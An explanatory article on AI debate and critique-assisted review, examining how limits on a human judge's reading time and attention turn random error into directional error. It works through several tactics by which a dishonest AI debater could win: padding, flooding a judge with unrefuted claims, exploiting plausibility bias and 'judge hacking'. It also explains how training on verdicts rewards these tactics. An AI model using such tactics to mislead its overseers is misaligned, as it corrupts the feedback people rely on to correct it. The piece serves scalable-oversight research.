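# How limits on a judge's time and attention affect AI debate and AI-assisted review

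## What a judge does in AI debate and AI-assisted review

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer reliably alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge reads their arguments and decides which answer is correct. The judge is usually a person, though some experiments use a weaker AI model. In critique-assisted review, one AI system lists flaws in another's work, and a human evaluator uses the list to decide whether the work is acceptable. Both methods are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of giving correct feedback to AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Both also leave the decision to someone with limited time, who may read too fast, skip a passage or lose track of the argument. These limits will reduce accuracy somewhat, but it is less clear whether they also help a dishonest AI system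 win.

### Debate, consultancy and critique-assisted review

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with an example in which a person asks two AI systems where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. In general, debate is a zero-sum game in which both systems see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the winner. Experimenters usually assign the sides in advance, with an honest debater arguing for the correct answer and a dishonest debater for an incorrect one.

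Consultancy is debate without the opponent. A single AI, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, which is equally likely to be right or wrong. In the holiday case, the judge would hear about Bali's beaches and weather and could ask questions, but nobody would have a reason to bring up the passport. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what the opponent adds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using human judges and questions about little-known technologies. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before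 the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

As an example of critique-assisted review, suppose an AI writes a short program to sort customer records by date. A second AI, the critic, reports that the program crashes on an empty list, that it reads 3 April as 4 March, and that one variable has a confusing name. A human reviewer checks these reports and accepts or rejects the program. The reviewer has to find out whether each report is true and whether it matters, and in the simplest version nobody defends the program. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by extending this arrangement. Their reasoning was that a system could both give answers and point out flaws in answers, but a reported flaw might itself be too hard to judge, so another system should be able to point out what is wrong with the report, and so on. *Cognitive Science*,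 a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes an AI "rater assistant", alongside debate, as a way to help human judges.

The judge's verdict can affect more than the question being debated, because it can also serve as the training reward. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which two systems debate, a human judges, and training rewards the systems according to the verdict. Its argument that a system trained this way would be safe depends partly on human input rewarding correct answers reliably enough. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a separate model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A model that predicts those verdicts well will also reproduce people's regular mistakes. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) have already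 put training on verdicts into practice. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and the judge's accuracy improved.

### Why lies should be harder to defend

The 2018 proposal rests on the premise that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this an empirical claim, which may hold in some settings and fail in others. They expect it to hold because a debate follows a single line of argument, while the full case for an answer is a large tree of points and counterpoints. The honest debater can refute a lie by finding one branch where it fails, without showing the judge the whole tree.

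A counting problem shows how this reduces the judge's work. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half again, Bob again picks the part with the false count, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge does some additions and checks whether that number is prime, whereas somebody would have had to check about a million numbers without the debate.

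The general result uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. *H* stands for the check that the judge can carry out. Without help, the judge evaluates *H*(*q*) for a question *q*. If a system proposes an answer *x*, the condition becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some answer passes the check. If a critic can then raise any objection *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that some answer passes whatever the objection. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to fast checks can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

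Irving and colleagues present this only as an analogy. The theorem assumes debaters who play perfectly, and the judge *H* is an algorithm that makes no mistakes and does not tire. A human judge has to follow the transcript and accept some unfamiliar instructions, for instance that a debater can lose because of one refuted point, even after making several others that sounded convincing. The 2018 paper also considers a debate 100 statements long whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. Such a judge is still powerful in theory, but Irving and colleagues suspected that people working this way would make more errors.

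*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is about whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. Language models of the time could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people would play both debaters and the judge, and they asked social scientists to help design them. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. Debaters picked at random could not settle this, because practised debaters might find lies that beginners miss. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. Above some threshold of ability, debaters would do best by helping the judge, and below it by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The threshold was an intuition, and they did not know which side of it people fall on.

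In one of their own informal trials, about a question in theoretical computer science, the layperson judging the debate misunderstood the question, the honest debater never noticed, and the layperson picked the lying debater. In the next trial, judges could interrupt with questions, and all of them chose correctly. Formal experiments have also had mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that earlier debates of one or two turns about short stories did not significantly improve accuracy. In their own experiment, which used longer debates, experienced human debaters, and judges who could ask questions, debate beat consultancy.

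### The reading budget

A judge's reading budget is the number of words the judge can read with understanding in the time allowed, calculated as reading speed multiplied by time. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read it at 175 to 300 words per minute. The calculation assumes that readers don't slow down over time. The data give this some support, since short reading tests did not produce faster rates than long ones.

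These rates are probably too high for judges. The participants were mostly university students, who read faster than older adults and people reading English as a second language. More importantly, Brysbaert counted only reading for comprehension or pleasure and left out proofreading and studying for facts. A judge looking for the faulty step in an argument is doing something closer to proofreading. In one of the excluded tests, students read college-level paragraphs and marked a word in each that did not fit. They averaged 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978.

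Irving and Askell capped one of their trial debates at 3,000 words and asked that judging take no more than 15 to 20 minutes.

| Reading rate (words per minute) | Budget in 15 minutes | Budget in 20 minutes | Time for 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 (searching for a misfit word, 1978) | 1,950 | 2,600 | 23 minutes |
| 175 (slow end for non-fiction) | 2,625 | 3,500 | 17 minutes |
| 238 (average for non-fiction) | 3,570 | 4,760 | 13 minutes |
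| 300 (fast end for non-fiction) | 4,500 | 6,000 | 10 minutes |

An average reader can read the transcript once and have two to seven minutes left to reread and decide. A slow reader may not finish, and someone reading at the pace of the error-spotting test certainly will not. Carro and colleagues kept their debates well within the limit. They capped each turn at 100 words to keep their judges' attention, so a whole debate was about 600 words, which takes two and a half minutes to read at the average rate.

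The budget measures how much a judge can take in, but not what the judge will miss when a transcript exceeds it. Missing passages from both sides alike has quite different consequences from missing passages that a debater can choose.

### Random and directional error

A judge's errors can be random, favouring neither side and no style of argument, or directional, meaning that a debater can cause them in its own favour by how it argues. The two kinds can't be distinguished from the judge's overall accuracy.

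Two hypothetical groups of judges are each right in 65% of debates. Group A's accuracy is the same however the debaters write. Group B is right 75% of the time when the dishonest side is brief and 55% when it pads, meaning it adds words that carry no new evidence or argument. The dishonest side pads in half of the debates, so group B's average is 65%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater wins when brief | 35% | 25% |
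| Dishonest debater wins when padding | 35% | 45% |
| Judges' overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |

Padding does not help a dishonest debater win when group A judges, but it raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points when group B judges, so training on group B's verdicts would reward it. About 45 debates of each kind are enough to put that gap two standard errors above zero, whereas Irving and Askell could not rule out that training would take millions of short human interactions. Once the dishonest debater has learned to pad every time, group B's accuracy falls to 55%, while group A's stays at 65%.

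Group A's errors increase the number of verdicts needed to establish that honesty wins more often than dishonesty. That number is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)², where *p* is the judge's accuracy, so 65% accuracy requires about 3.4 times as many verdicts as 75%. The noisier reward slows the debaters' learning but doesn't change what they learn. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) similarly distinguishes noise in human answers, which a procedure can overcome by sampling enough of them, from systematic error, which requires a separate kind of robustness.

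Whether adding judges helps also depends on the kind of error. If three judges each have a 65% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 72% of the time. If a trick lowers each judge's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 43% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Even when the dishonest side pads, Group B's judges favour the honest side 55 to 45, so a debater free to choose its answer, as in the original proposal, would do better choosing the correct one. Padding has cut the advantage of honesty from 50 points to 10, though an honest debater might also pad and regain some of it. A style that helps whoever uses it still causes directional error, because it gives debaters a reason to work on style, but it favours dishonesty only if the dishonest side gains more from it.

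UK AISI lists limited attention among the reasons why human raters may introduce systematic error into a training signal. Limited attention can also cause random error, as when a judge drifts off at arbitrary moments. The error is systematic when, for example, a judge gives up on the rebuttal because the other side's opening ran so long. Random error becomes systematic when a debater can influence where the judge's attention fails, and training pushes debaters towards doing so. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the general argument that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Other researchers use the term "judge hacking" for cases where a debater wins by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

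In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered roughly at random. Then an honest and a dishonest debater, who could both see the whole image, each claimed a digit and took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of these games. The judge's remaining errors followed a pattern that a dishonest debater could exploit, since it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only the bright pixels of a digit, so an honest debater could not point to the dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

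Researchers can test human judges for directional error by changing how one side argues while keeping the evidence the same, for the honest and the dishonest side in turn. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this with 369 participants in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They found that four manipulations taken together moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, although the effect of padding alone was not statistically significant.

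## Time limits and mental load in a single judgement

The simplest limit on a judge is lack of time. Its effect on accuracy depends on what the judge is reading, because an extra minute helps if the evidence is good but does harm if it is misleading.

### A model of judging to a deadline

Suppose a judge reads for *T* seconds and keeps a running score of the evidence. Each second of reading moves the score towards the correct answer by μ on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ. After *T* seconds the expected score is μ*T*, while the random variation has grown only to σ√*T*, because some of the fluctuations cancel out. At the deadline the judge picks whichever answer the score favours. The probability that this is the correct answer is

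Φ(μ*T* / σ√*T*) = Φ(*k*√*T*),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and *k* = μ/σ is the quality of the evidence. Psychologists use fuller versions of this model to explain quick choices, including versions in which people stop as soon as they feel sure.

A judge who is right 65% of the time after 60 seconds has a *k* of about 0.05 and should be right 71% of the time after 120 seconds. Each extra minute helps less, because doubling the time multiplies *k*√*T* by only 1.41. This judge would need about 11 minutes to reach 90%. If the material is misleading, *k* is negative and the judge becomes less accurate with more time.

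| Time | Accuracy if the judge is 65% right at 60 seconds | Accuracy if the judge is 45% right at 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 61% | 46% |
| 60 seconds | 65% | 45% |
| 90 seconds | 68% | 44% |
| 120 seconds | 71% | 43% |
| 5 minutes | 81% | 39% |

When *k* is positive, a shorter deadline only adds random error, which moves the judge's accuracy towards 50%. If the dishonest debater makes *k* negative, for instance by quoting a passage out of context, the error is directional and a short deadline protects the judge a little.

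The model assumes that the second minute is as informative as the first and that the judge uses all the time available. Real judges may finish a short argument or stop early, in which case extra time makes less difference than in the table. Accuracy can also stay flat because some questions are much harder than others. If judges see the answer to 40% of the questions immediately and can only guess at the rest, they will be right 70% of the time whatever the deadline.

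### Ninety seconds with a long story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 crowd workers, acting as judges, 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. Most of the stories were science fiction of about 5,000 words. At Brysbaert's average rate of 238 words per minute, reading one would take 21 minutes, so a judge could read about 7% of it. Freelance writers who knew the whole story had written an argument for each answer and selected up to three supporting quotations. The writers earned $0.10 each time a judge chose the answer they had argued for if it was correct, and $0.50 if it was incorrect, because arguing for a wrong answer is harder.

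The workers could read the question and both answers for as long as they liked before starting the timer. They then saw the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with the snippets and arguments. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the story. After 90 seconds the text disappeared, and they had another 30 seconds to enter an answer.

For each question, Parrish and colleagues used a wrong answer that met at least one of two criteria: it had fooled most readers in an earlier timed test, or most people who had read the whole story considered it the best distractor. About half of the wrong answers met both.

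| What the worker saw | Accuracy, both criteria | Accuracy, fooled timed readers only | Accuracy, best distractor only | Median time, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% | 69 seconds |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% | 57 seconds |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points and saved workers 15 seconds. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower when workers also had the arguments, though Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect. In the deadline model, the snippets improved *k*. For the questions that met both criteria, the median times imply that *k* was about 1.5 times as high with snippets as with the story alone. Workers with only the story would have needed about two minutes to match the accuracy that workers with snippets reached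 in 54 seconds.

The arguments may have failed to help because judges had too little time to read them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and each snippet up to 250. At those limits, two arguments and six snippets total 2,500 characters, or about 417 words at six characters per word, including the space. An average reader needs 105 seconds to read that much, and someone reading 175 words per minute needs 143. The writers chose an average of 2.4 snippets per argument, which reduces the average reader's time to 92 seconds but still leaves no time to look at the story. The two arguments alone take 42 seconds. Not every argument will have reached the limit, but both arguments in the example that Parrish and colleagues print come close to it.

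Yet the median worker who had the arguments stopped after 57 seconds, only three seconds later than the median worker who had just the snippets. Many workers with the arguments must have skimmed or skipped them, or read them instead of looking through the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

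Pay may partly explain why people stopped early. Workers received $0.15 per task and another $0.40 if they were right. Under the deadline model, someone who is right 70% of the time after 57 seconds would be right about 75% of the time after 90. But if another task is always available, staying the full 90 seconds cuts earnings from about $27 to about $18 per hour of timed work. A judge's effective deadline can therefore be much shorter than the official one.

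Parrish and colleagues had tried other time limits in a pilot with 55 workers. Everyone had 60 seconds in the first round. Several workers then said they had too little time to read the arguments, so half of the questions in the second round had a limit of 90 seconds. In the third round, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. The paper's main text and Appendix F describe the results differently. According to the main text, the limit made virtually no difference, and people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. According to Appendix F, accuracy rose very slightly from 60 to 90 seconds, and the increase with longer limits was largest when workers saw only the story. Both descriptions could be right if accuracy rose for the story alone and stayed level or fell when workers had snippets or arguments.

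The deadline model predicts a rise of six percentage points between 60 and 120 seconds for a judge who starts at 65%. With about 480 independent judgements at each limit, such a rise would be two standard errors above zero. The pilot collected five judgements on each of more than a thousand questions, so a rise of that size would probably have shown up. Still, the pilot is a weak test of the model because writers also received feedback between rounds and judges had more practice. In the main experiment, practice alone added about four points. A longer limit also doesn't affect judges who would have stopped after a minute anyway.

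Workers who spent longer on the main task were also no more accurate on average. Time and accuracy had a very slight positive correlation when workers had the arguments, but it was not significant. This comparison is between different people, and a slow reader may need 80 seconds to cover what a fast reader covers in 50, so it doesn't show how having more time would affect the same person's accuracy.

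One result does point to directional error. Compared with workers who had seen only the story, workers were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an argument's answer for every 10 additional words in the argument, and 4.2 points more likely for every additional snippet. A writer might therefore win more often by adding words and snippets, whether or not the answer is correct. However, Parrish and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, and the writers of longer arguments may have had more evidence. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers were also about equally long, so neither side gained overall.

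### Five minutes and a rebuttal

In the single-turn study, the writers on the two sides did not respond to each other, so a misleading argument could go unanswered. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments to the same material and gave judges much more time.

Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelance judges and ran a pilot in which the judges first read the arguments with no time limit and without the story. The 16 most accurate went on to the main experiment. In the pilot, they had taken a median of 73 seconds over the opening arguments, 56 over the counter-arguments, and 117 once they could look at the story. A quarter of their first judgements took longer than 101 seconds, and a quarter of their judgements with the story took longer than 195. Those two figures add up to 296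 seconds, and Parrish and colleagues set the limit for each judgement at five minutes, which they intended to be enough even for the longer and harder questions.

In the main experiment, the judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with the story available both times. For comparison, they judged other questions with only the story and snippets. They could also abstain. At first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure, and Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75%.

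| Incentive to abstain and verdict | Snippets only: correct / incorrect / abstained | Snippets and arguments: correct / incorrect / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, first verdict | 74.8% / 17.1% / 8.0% | 72.8% / 20.4% / 6.8% |
| Weak, second verdict | 74.8% / 17.5% / 7.7% | 72.2% / 20.7% / 7.1% |
| Strong, first verdict | 63.3% / 13.7% / 23.0% | 60.6% / 13.3% / 26.1% |
| Strong, second verdict | 66.7% / 13.7% / 19.6% | 64.7% / 13.3% / 22.0% |

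When abstentions are excluded, neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments had a significant effect on accuracy. With the weak incentive, about 81% of the judges' answers were correct without arguments and 78% with them. With the strong incentive, the figures were almost identical. With only sixteen judges, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect in either direction.

These results make it less likely that the 90-second limit was the main reason arguments failed to help in the single-turn study. Judges who had more than three times as long and could read rebuttals also did no better with arguments than without them. These judges were more accurate overall than the crowd workers, but the extra time may not be the reason, because Parrish and colleagues had selected them for accuracy and allowed them to abstain.

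The material itself may explain more. In a sample of the questions, the researchers found some with one clearly correct answer and others, such as those about a story's mood, for which both answers were somewhat defensible. Debate could hardly have shown judges a decisive error in either answer to the second kind of question. Several judges also reported picking the answer with the more detailed argument, a habit that a debater could exploit however much time the judge has.

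No main experiment in either study randomly assigned judges to different time limits. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no debate experiment that did. Recent work tends to vary the format instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when a consultant argued against the judge's initial belief. Carro and colleagues capped the length of each turn and told debaters not to end it with a summary. It is still unknown how much accuracy judges would lose in debates like these if they had half the time.

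### Mental load and belief in false statements

A judge can have plenty of time and still lack attention, for instance when trying to remember an earlier argument while reading a new one. Psychologists study this by giving people a second task to do while they read. The best-known experiments suggest that mental load makes people believe false statements in particular, which would be worse for debate than a general loss of accuracy.

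In the main experiment of *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990), participants learned the supposed meanings of Hopi words from sentences such as "A tica is a fox". Each sentence was followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it as quickly as possible. Later they had to recall which sentences had been true. According to *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005), participants correctly classified 55% of both the true and the false sentences when there was no tone. When there was a tone, they correctly classified 58% of the true sentences but only 35% of the false ones.

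Gilbert and his co-authors explained this with Spinoza's idea that people automatically believe a statement when they understand it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. On their account, an interruption prevents the second step, so the person goes on believing the statement. They contrasted this with Descartes's idea that people can understand a statement first and then decide whether to believe it.

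Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, applied the idea to decisions. Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which true statements were in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 among numbers moving across the screen.

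According to an essay on the website Read the Sequences, participants who searched for digits recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the statements made the crime seem worse. Participants without the extra task recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively. In another of the 1993 experiments, participants under time pressure instead of the digit task also used false information when judging a college student.

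Later research gives reasons to doubt that these findings carry over to debate, where they would mean that a shortage of time or attention helps whichever side makes false claims. The first crime-report experiment had only 35 participants, and the closest attempt to repeat it did not find the effect of load. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) first had 74 students listen to the crime reports, while half of them counted the forms of the French verb *avoir*. One speaker gave the true statements and another the false ones. They then had 43 students read the reports on a screen while half of them watched for the digit 5, almost as in 1993.

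False statements influenced the students' judgements in both experiments, but load did not significantly increase their influence. The gap between the judgements of the two criminals was 0.48 standard deviations with load and 0.57 without it in the first experiment, and 1.35 with load and 1.00 without it in the second. Load did make people worse at remembering statements in general, which is closer to random error. Both experiments were large enough to detect an effect the size of the original one, but could have missed a smaller one. Students also responded correctly on only 18% of the digit task's trials, so they may have paid little attention to it.

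More worryingly, Pantazi and colleagues found that the false statements swayed even the students who had no second task. These students knew which speaker or colour marked the false statements and could give the reports their full attention. More time or fewer distractions might therefore not be enough to stop a judge from using a claim that the opponent has refuted. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests that this tendency is weaker when people read separate statements in a list than when the statements form a story.

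Other studies narrowed the effect of load to certain kinds of statement. Hasson and colleagues noticed that the Hopi sentences are uninformative when false, because a tica that is not a fox could be anything. They showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them, and interrupted some of the trials. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true if the statements were uninformative when false, such as "this person walks barefoot to work". Interruptions had no such effect on statements that were informative when false, such as "this person is a liberal". Students may remember such a person as a conservative, without storing the original statement and a note that it was false.

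A second experiment with 16 students tested whether people believe statements before learning if they are true. The students read a statement and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. When the statement implied the word, they recognised it faster if they knew the statement was true than if they did not yet know whether it was. If they had automatically believed the unverified statement, they should have been equally fast in both cases.

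Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment in a preregistered study and varied how plausible the sentences were. Interrupted participants did not treat implausible sentences as true, and seemed to take them as false from the start. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding a sentence always means believing it.

The original memory tests also have a weakness, because people who have forgotten a label may guess "true". Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 participants advertising claims, most of which had a badge marking them as true or false. Participants remembered the two kinds of badge equally well, even when most of the claims were true or most were false. Participants had no second task,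 so the result is evidence about how people store truth and falsity but does not directly test the effect of load.

The evidence that mental load makes people accept false statements in general is weak. The effect may be real for plausible statements that are uninformative when false, and false statements can influence people even without load.

### Claims the judge has no time to check

In these psychology experiments, the researchers told participants which statements were false. A debate judge has no such labels, and the nearest equivalent is the opponent's rebuttal, which may be wrong and which a hurried judge may never reach. The outcome then depends on how people treat a claim they have read but not checked.

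If people believe a claim until they have time to reject it, the debater who makes it gets a head start. The deadline model can include this by starting the judge's score some distance towards the dishonest debater's answer. Accuracy is then Φ(*k*√*T* − *b*/√*T*), where *b* is the size of the head start. The table uses the judge who is right 65% of the time after 60 seconds, with *b* set so that the head start lowers this to 55%.

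| Time | Accuracy without a head start | Accuracy with a head start for the dishonest debater |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 61% | 46% |
| 60 seconds | 65% | 55% |
| 120 seconds | 71% | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 81% | 77% |

On this hypothesis, a modest bias does serious harm when the deadline is short. At 30 seconds the dishonest debater wins more than half of the debates, while at five minutes the head start lowers the judge's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. If the head start goes to whoever speaks first, choosing the order at random removes most of the loss in average accuracy. After 60 seconds the judge would be right 74% of the time when the honest debater goes first and 55% when the dishonest one does, which averages to about 65%.

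The results of Pantazi and colleagues suggest a different problem, which is that a false claim may keep some of its influence even after an attentive judge learns it is false. Such a claim would act less like a head start and more like a reduction in *k*. Extra time would then improve the judgement more slowly, or make it worse if *k* became negative. A dishonest debater could gain from making a false claim even when the judge reads the rebuttal.

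People can also leave an unchecked claim undecided. The claim then helps neither side, and too little time mainly produces random error. Judges in the two-turn study did this when they were rewarded for it, abstaining in 20 to 26% of cases with the strong incentive. But they needed some encouragement. Several said they had avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive or because they thought their job was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

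The findings of Vorms and colleagues make it more likely that judges go by plausibility, which would favour the debater with the more believable claims. A dishonest debater can search many false claims for one that sounds right, while an honest debater has to defend the truth even if it is surprising. In the holiday example, the claim that an expedited passport takes two weeks sounds reasonable, and a judge with no time to look it up will probably accept it. If a strike at the passport office had raised the true processing time to three months, the honest debater would have had the unlikely story. Time pressure would then favour the dishonest debater on questions with surprising answers and the honest debater on questions with obvious ones, where debate is least needed.

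None of the load experiments had people choose between two opposing arguments, so these consequences for debate are inferences. A debate also gives the judge some protection that the experiments lacked. When both sides make plausible claims that contradict each other, the judge cannot accept both, and the disagreement shows that something needs checking. The judge gets no such warning with a consultant, or in the simplest form of critique-assisted review, where nobody answers the critic. In that kind of review, a reviewer who has no time to test a plausible bug report may reject a working program.

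## Flooding: more claims than can be answered

If a hurried judge may accept a plausible claim without checking it, a dishonest debater has a reason to make many such claims. Flooding means making more separate claims than the opponent can answer or the judge can check. Unlike padding, it works even within a strict word limit. The case that it pays rests on four premises:

1. A false claim takes fewer words to make than to refute.
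2. Both sides have the same word limit.
3. The judge cannot check the claims that the opponent leaves unanswered.
4. The judge counts unanswered claims in favour of the debater who made them.

If all four hold, flooding causes directional error, because a dishonest debater can produce unanswered claims at will.

### Ten claims in 250 words

Suppose Alice and Bob, debating the holiday again, have 250 words per turn. Bob fills his turn with ten false claims of 25 words each, about flights, hotels, visas and the weather. Alice needs 75 words to refute each claim, because she has to explain what is wrong with it and give evidence. She has room to refute three, which leaves seven unanswered. Answering all ten would take her 750 words, or three turns, and by then Bob could have made another twenty.

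The share of claims that Alice can answer is roughly the length of a claim divided by the length of a rebuttal, however long the turns are. Shorter turns reduce the number of unanswered claims but not their share. In the 100-word turns that Carro and colleagues used, Bob could make four claims and Alice could answer one. The length of a rebuttal matters much more:

| Words per rebuttal | Claims answered in 250 words | Claims left standing | Words needed to answer all ten |
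|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 0 | 250 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| 75 | 3 | 7 | 750 |
| 125 | 2 | 8 | 1,250 |

Whether Bob's seven unrefuted claims win the debate depends on how the judge combines the scores for each claim. Suppose Alice's opening made three claims with evidence for each, and Bob didn't answer them. The judge finds each of her claims fairly convincing and gives it 8 points out of 10. Bob's claims, which come without evidence, get 4 points each, or 0 if Alice has refuted them.

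| How the judge combines claims | Bob: ten claims, three refuted | Alice: three claims, none refuted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the points | 28 | 24 | Bob |
| Averages the points | 2.8 | 8 | Alice |
| Disregards a speech that contains a demonstrated falsehood | 0 | 24 | Alice |

Bob wins only if the judge adds, and then only narrowly. At 3 points per bare assertion he would have 21 and lose.

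Under the proposal by Irving and colleagues, judges do something close to disregarding the speech, since a debater can lose because of one refuted point. If Bob floods the debate with ten false claims, Alice needs to refute only one. Suppose that for each false claim there is an independent 30% chance that Alice can refute it conclusively in a single turn, and that she knows which ones she can refute. She then catches Bob 30% of the time if he makes one claim, 66% if he makes three, and 97% if he makes ten, so he would do better to make one carefully chosen claim.

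The rule also hurts honest debaters. If Alice makes an honest mistake in 2% of her claims, a speech with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake. Bob can also avoid the rule by flooding the debate with true but irrelevant statements, such as "Bali has good surfing." Alice then has no falsehood to expose and has to explain why the statements don't matter, although one explanation may cover several of them.

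### The Gish gallop

The best-known name for flooding, the "Gish gallop", comes from public debates about evolution. Eugenie Scott, the founding director of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), coined it in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994) after Duane Gish, a creationist who often debated biologists. She was describing formats in which one speaker could talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make far more errors than an opponent could correct. Her more recent definition, as reported by NCSE (2023), covers any mass of information, "accurate or not", that the opponent has no chance of refuting in the time available. The term has since spread to politics, and Scientific American (2024) applied it to Donald Trump's performance in the June 2024 presidential debate.

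Scott gives an example of how a short claim can need a long answer. A creationist says, in about 14 words, that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The biologist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and that a famous scientist's opinion does not settle the matter. Yet Scott explains the confusion about Gould to her own readers in one 20-word sentence. The answer takes much longer in a debate because the audience may not know the basic science. The length of a rebuttal therefore depends heavily on how much the judge knows, and AI debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters.

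AI debates can make rebuttals shorter by giving debaters a source to quote. In the story debates by Parrish and colleagues, a snippet of 250 characters, or about 40 words, could directly contradict a false claim. Debaters can also answer several claims together if the claims share a mistake. If Bob's ten claims all come from the same outdated guidebook, Alice may need only one rebuttal. Other rules make rebuttals longer. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, required AI debaters to quote the opponent's exact claim before countering it. This prevents misrepresentation, but it would add 25 words to each of Alice's rebuttals, leaving her room to answer only two claims in a turn.

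Unanswered claims also did damage in Scott's experience. Even after a biologist had dealt with several errors, the audience would ask why the biologist hadn't answered some other point. This is weak evidence about judges, because she says most of the audience usually supported the creationist from the start, and they may have held on to unanswered points because they already liked the conclusion.

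Scott recommended debating a limited number of topics in short turns. One side would speak on an agreed topic for 10 minutes, the other would reply for 5, and the first would finish with 2. They would then swap roles for the next topic. This format protects the replying side by restricting the topic. The reply is only half as long as the opening, so without that restriction the replying side would fall even further behind than with equal time. Scott also found radio and television easier, because she could interrupt and ask what a claim implied.

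The judge might check the unanswered claims personally, but this takes time. An average reader who has 15 to 20 minutes for a 3,000-word debate finishes reading with two to seven minutes left, as calculated earlier. If Bob's 25-word claims fill half of the transcript, there are 60 of them, and at a minute per check the judge can look up only two to seven. Cross-examination reduces the judge's work to checking one alleged error, although it can fail against an obfuscated argument.

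### Spreading and dropped arguments

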